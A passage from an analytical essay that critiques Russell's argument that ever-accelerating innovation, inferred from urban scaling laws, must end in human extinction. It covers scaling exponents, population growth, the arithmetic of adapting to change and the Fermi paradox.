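If major innovations can't come less than 20 years apart, the scheme fails about 330 years after it began, because the tenth cycle would need its successor after 19.6 years. Such a society could not remain stable at Russell's top speed. If it kept growing this way, it would eventually need the next breakthrough sooner than anyone could make it.

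The evidence that innovations must come ever faster is much weaker than the arithmetic. The exponent comes from comparing different cities at one time, and a single city need not follow the same curve as it grows. Depersin and Barthelemy (2018) tracked traffic delays in American cities over time and found that individual cities did not follow the pattern that appeared across cities. Arcaute and colleagues (2015) found that exponents for England and Wales depended on where they drew city boundaries, and that many were close to 1. With an exponent of exactly 1, growth is exponential and does not require innovations to come ever faster.

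The equation also assumes that cities turn surplus output into more inhabitants. Kremer's model of world population made a similar assumption, and that assumption failed when richer families had fewer children. A city that uses its surplus for leisure, health or cleaner air can stop growing without running out of anything. Under the equation, this kind of growth cannot continue if innovation has a top speed, but people can avoid the need for ever-faster innovation by ending the growth.

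### Life at a constant high speed

Russell calls a constant maximum rate of innovation "hardly a sustainable limit." He is right that an end to acceleration would not bring relief by itself, because the amount of change that people and ecosystems have to adjust to depends on the rate. A steady rate that was too high killed the forest and, in the backlog example, left people further and further behind.

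Slow laboratory work or a shortage of researchers could cap innovation at a pace people can adapt to. Russell calls the final world "ultra-fast" but doesn't estimate the maximum rate of innovation or the limit of human adaptation.

Adaptation can also catch up if the rate of change stays constant. Suppose change stays at four units a year and the capacity to absorb it starts at one but rises by 0.1 units each year, through better schools or faster courts. Capacity matches the rate of change after 30 years, when the backlog of unabsorbed change peaks at 45 units, and people clear the backlog by year 60. If change kept growing exponentially, the same improvement in capacity would never be enough. A constant rate does not make breakdown inevitable, though a society might not survive the peak backlog.

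The strain may also depend on the percentage that changes each year. Rebuilding 100 houses a year would disrupt a town of 1,000 houses far more than a city of 100,000. If the yearly amount of innovation stays constant, it becomes a shrinking share of what already exists. This helps with buildings and institutions, but less with a person who has to learn 100 new things a year, because that person's memory does not grow with the stock of knowledge. If innovation instead settles at a constant percentage, the yearly amount keeps rising and Russell's objection applies again.

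### Whether humanity has a long future

Russell's claim that nobody can have both endless acceleration and a long future is sound if there is any limit to the change that people can survive. His forecast of extinction within about a century also requires that acceleration continue until it destroys the species. He supports this by asking how an acceleration as old as life could ever stop. But research effort may stop growing while ideas get harder to find, useful discoveries may run out, or people may decide to slow down. Any of these could produce a slow era after a fast one, and Russell doesn't rule any of them out.

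He considers the possibility that a few people might survive in newly green polar regions or in self-sufficient shelters built by the wealthy. He argues that they would still be inventive, so the acceleration would slowly begin again and lead to the same end. But he admits that humanity would then not have gone extinct. He also describes an indigenous people of the Brazilian rainforest as "just ten thousand years behind us". If rebuilding took even a fraction of that time, a few cycles would amount to a long future, though parts of it would be miserable.

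His own history gives a better reason to doubt that inventive people must innovate ever faster. He notes that Stone Age tools stayed the same for thousands of years. The people who made them had language and intelligence, but there weren't many of them, and they had few ways to share or store what they learned. Innovation leads to more innovation only when enough people can build on it, so a small group of survivors might stay at nearly the same level of technology for a very long time.

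Russell also appeals to the physicist Enrico Fermi's question about why we see no sign of other civilisations, and answers that technological species last only briefly. The lack of signs is poor evidence for this, because there may be no such species nearby to begin with. Sandberg, Drexler and Ord calculated in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (2018) that, given how little scientists know about the origin of life and intelligence, there is a substantial chance that humanity is alone in the observable universe. A civilisation that had finished innovating and settled into a quiet existence might also be hard to detect.

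A slow era would help only people who survived the fast era before it. In the machine-research example, productivity doubles ten times in 34 years, which is less than one working life. Many institutions and ecosystems would have little time to respond, so their survival would depend mainly on the total amount of change. A later slowdown in innovation would not bring back a forest that had died or undo a war fought with weapons from the first ten years.
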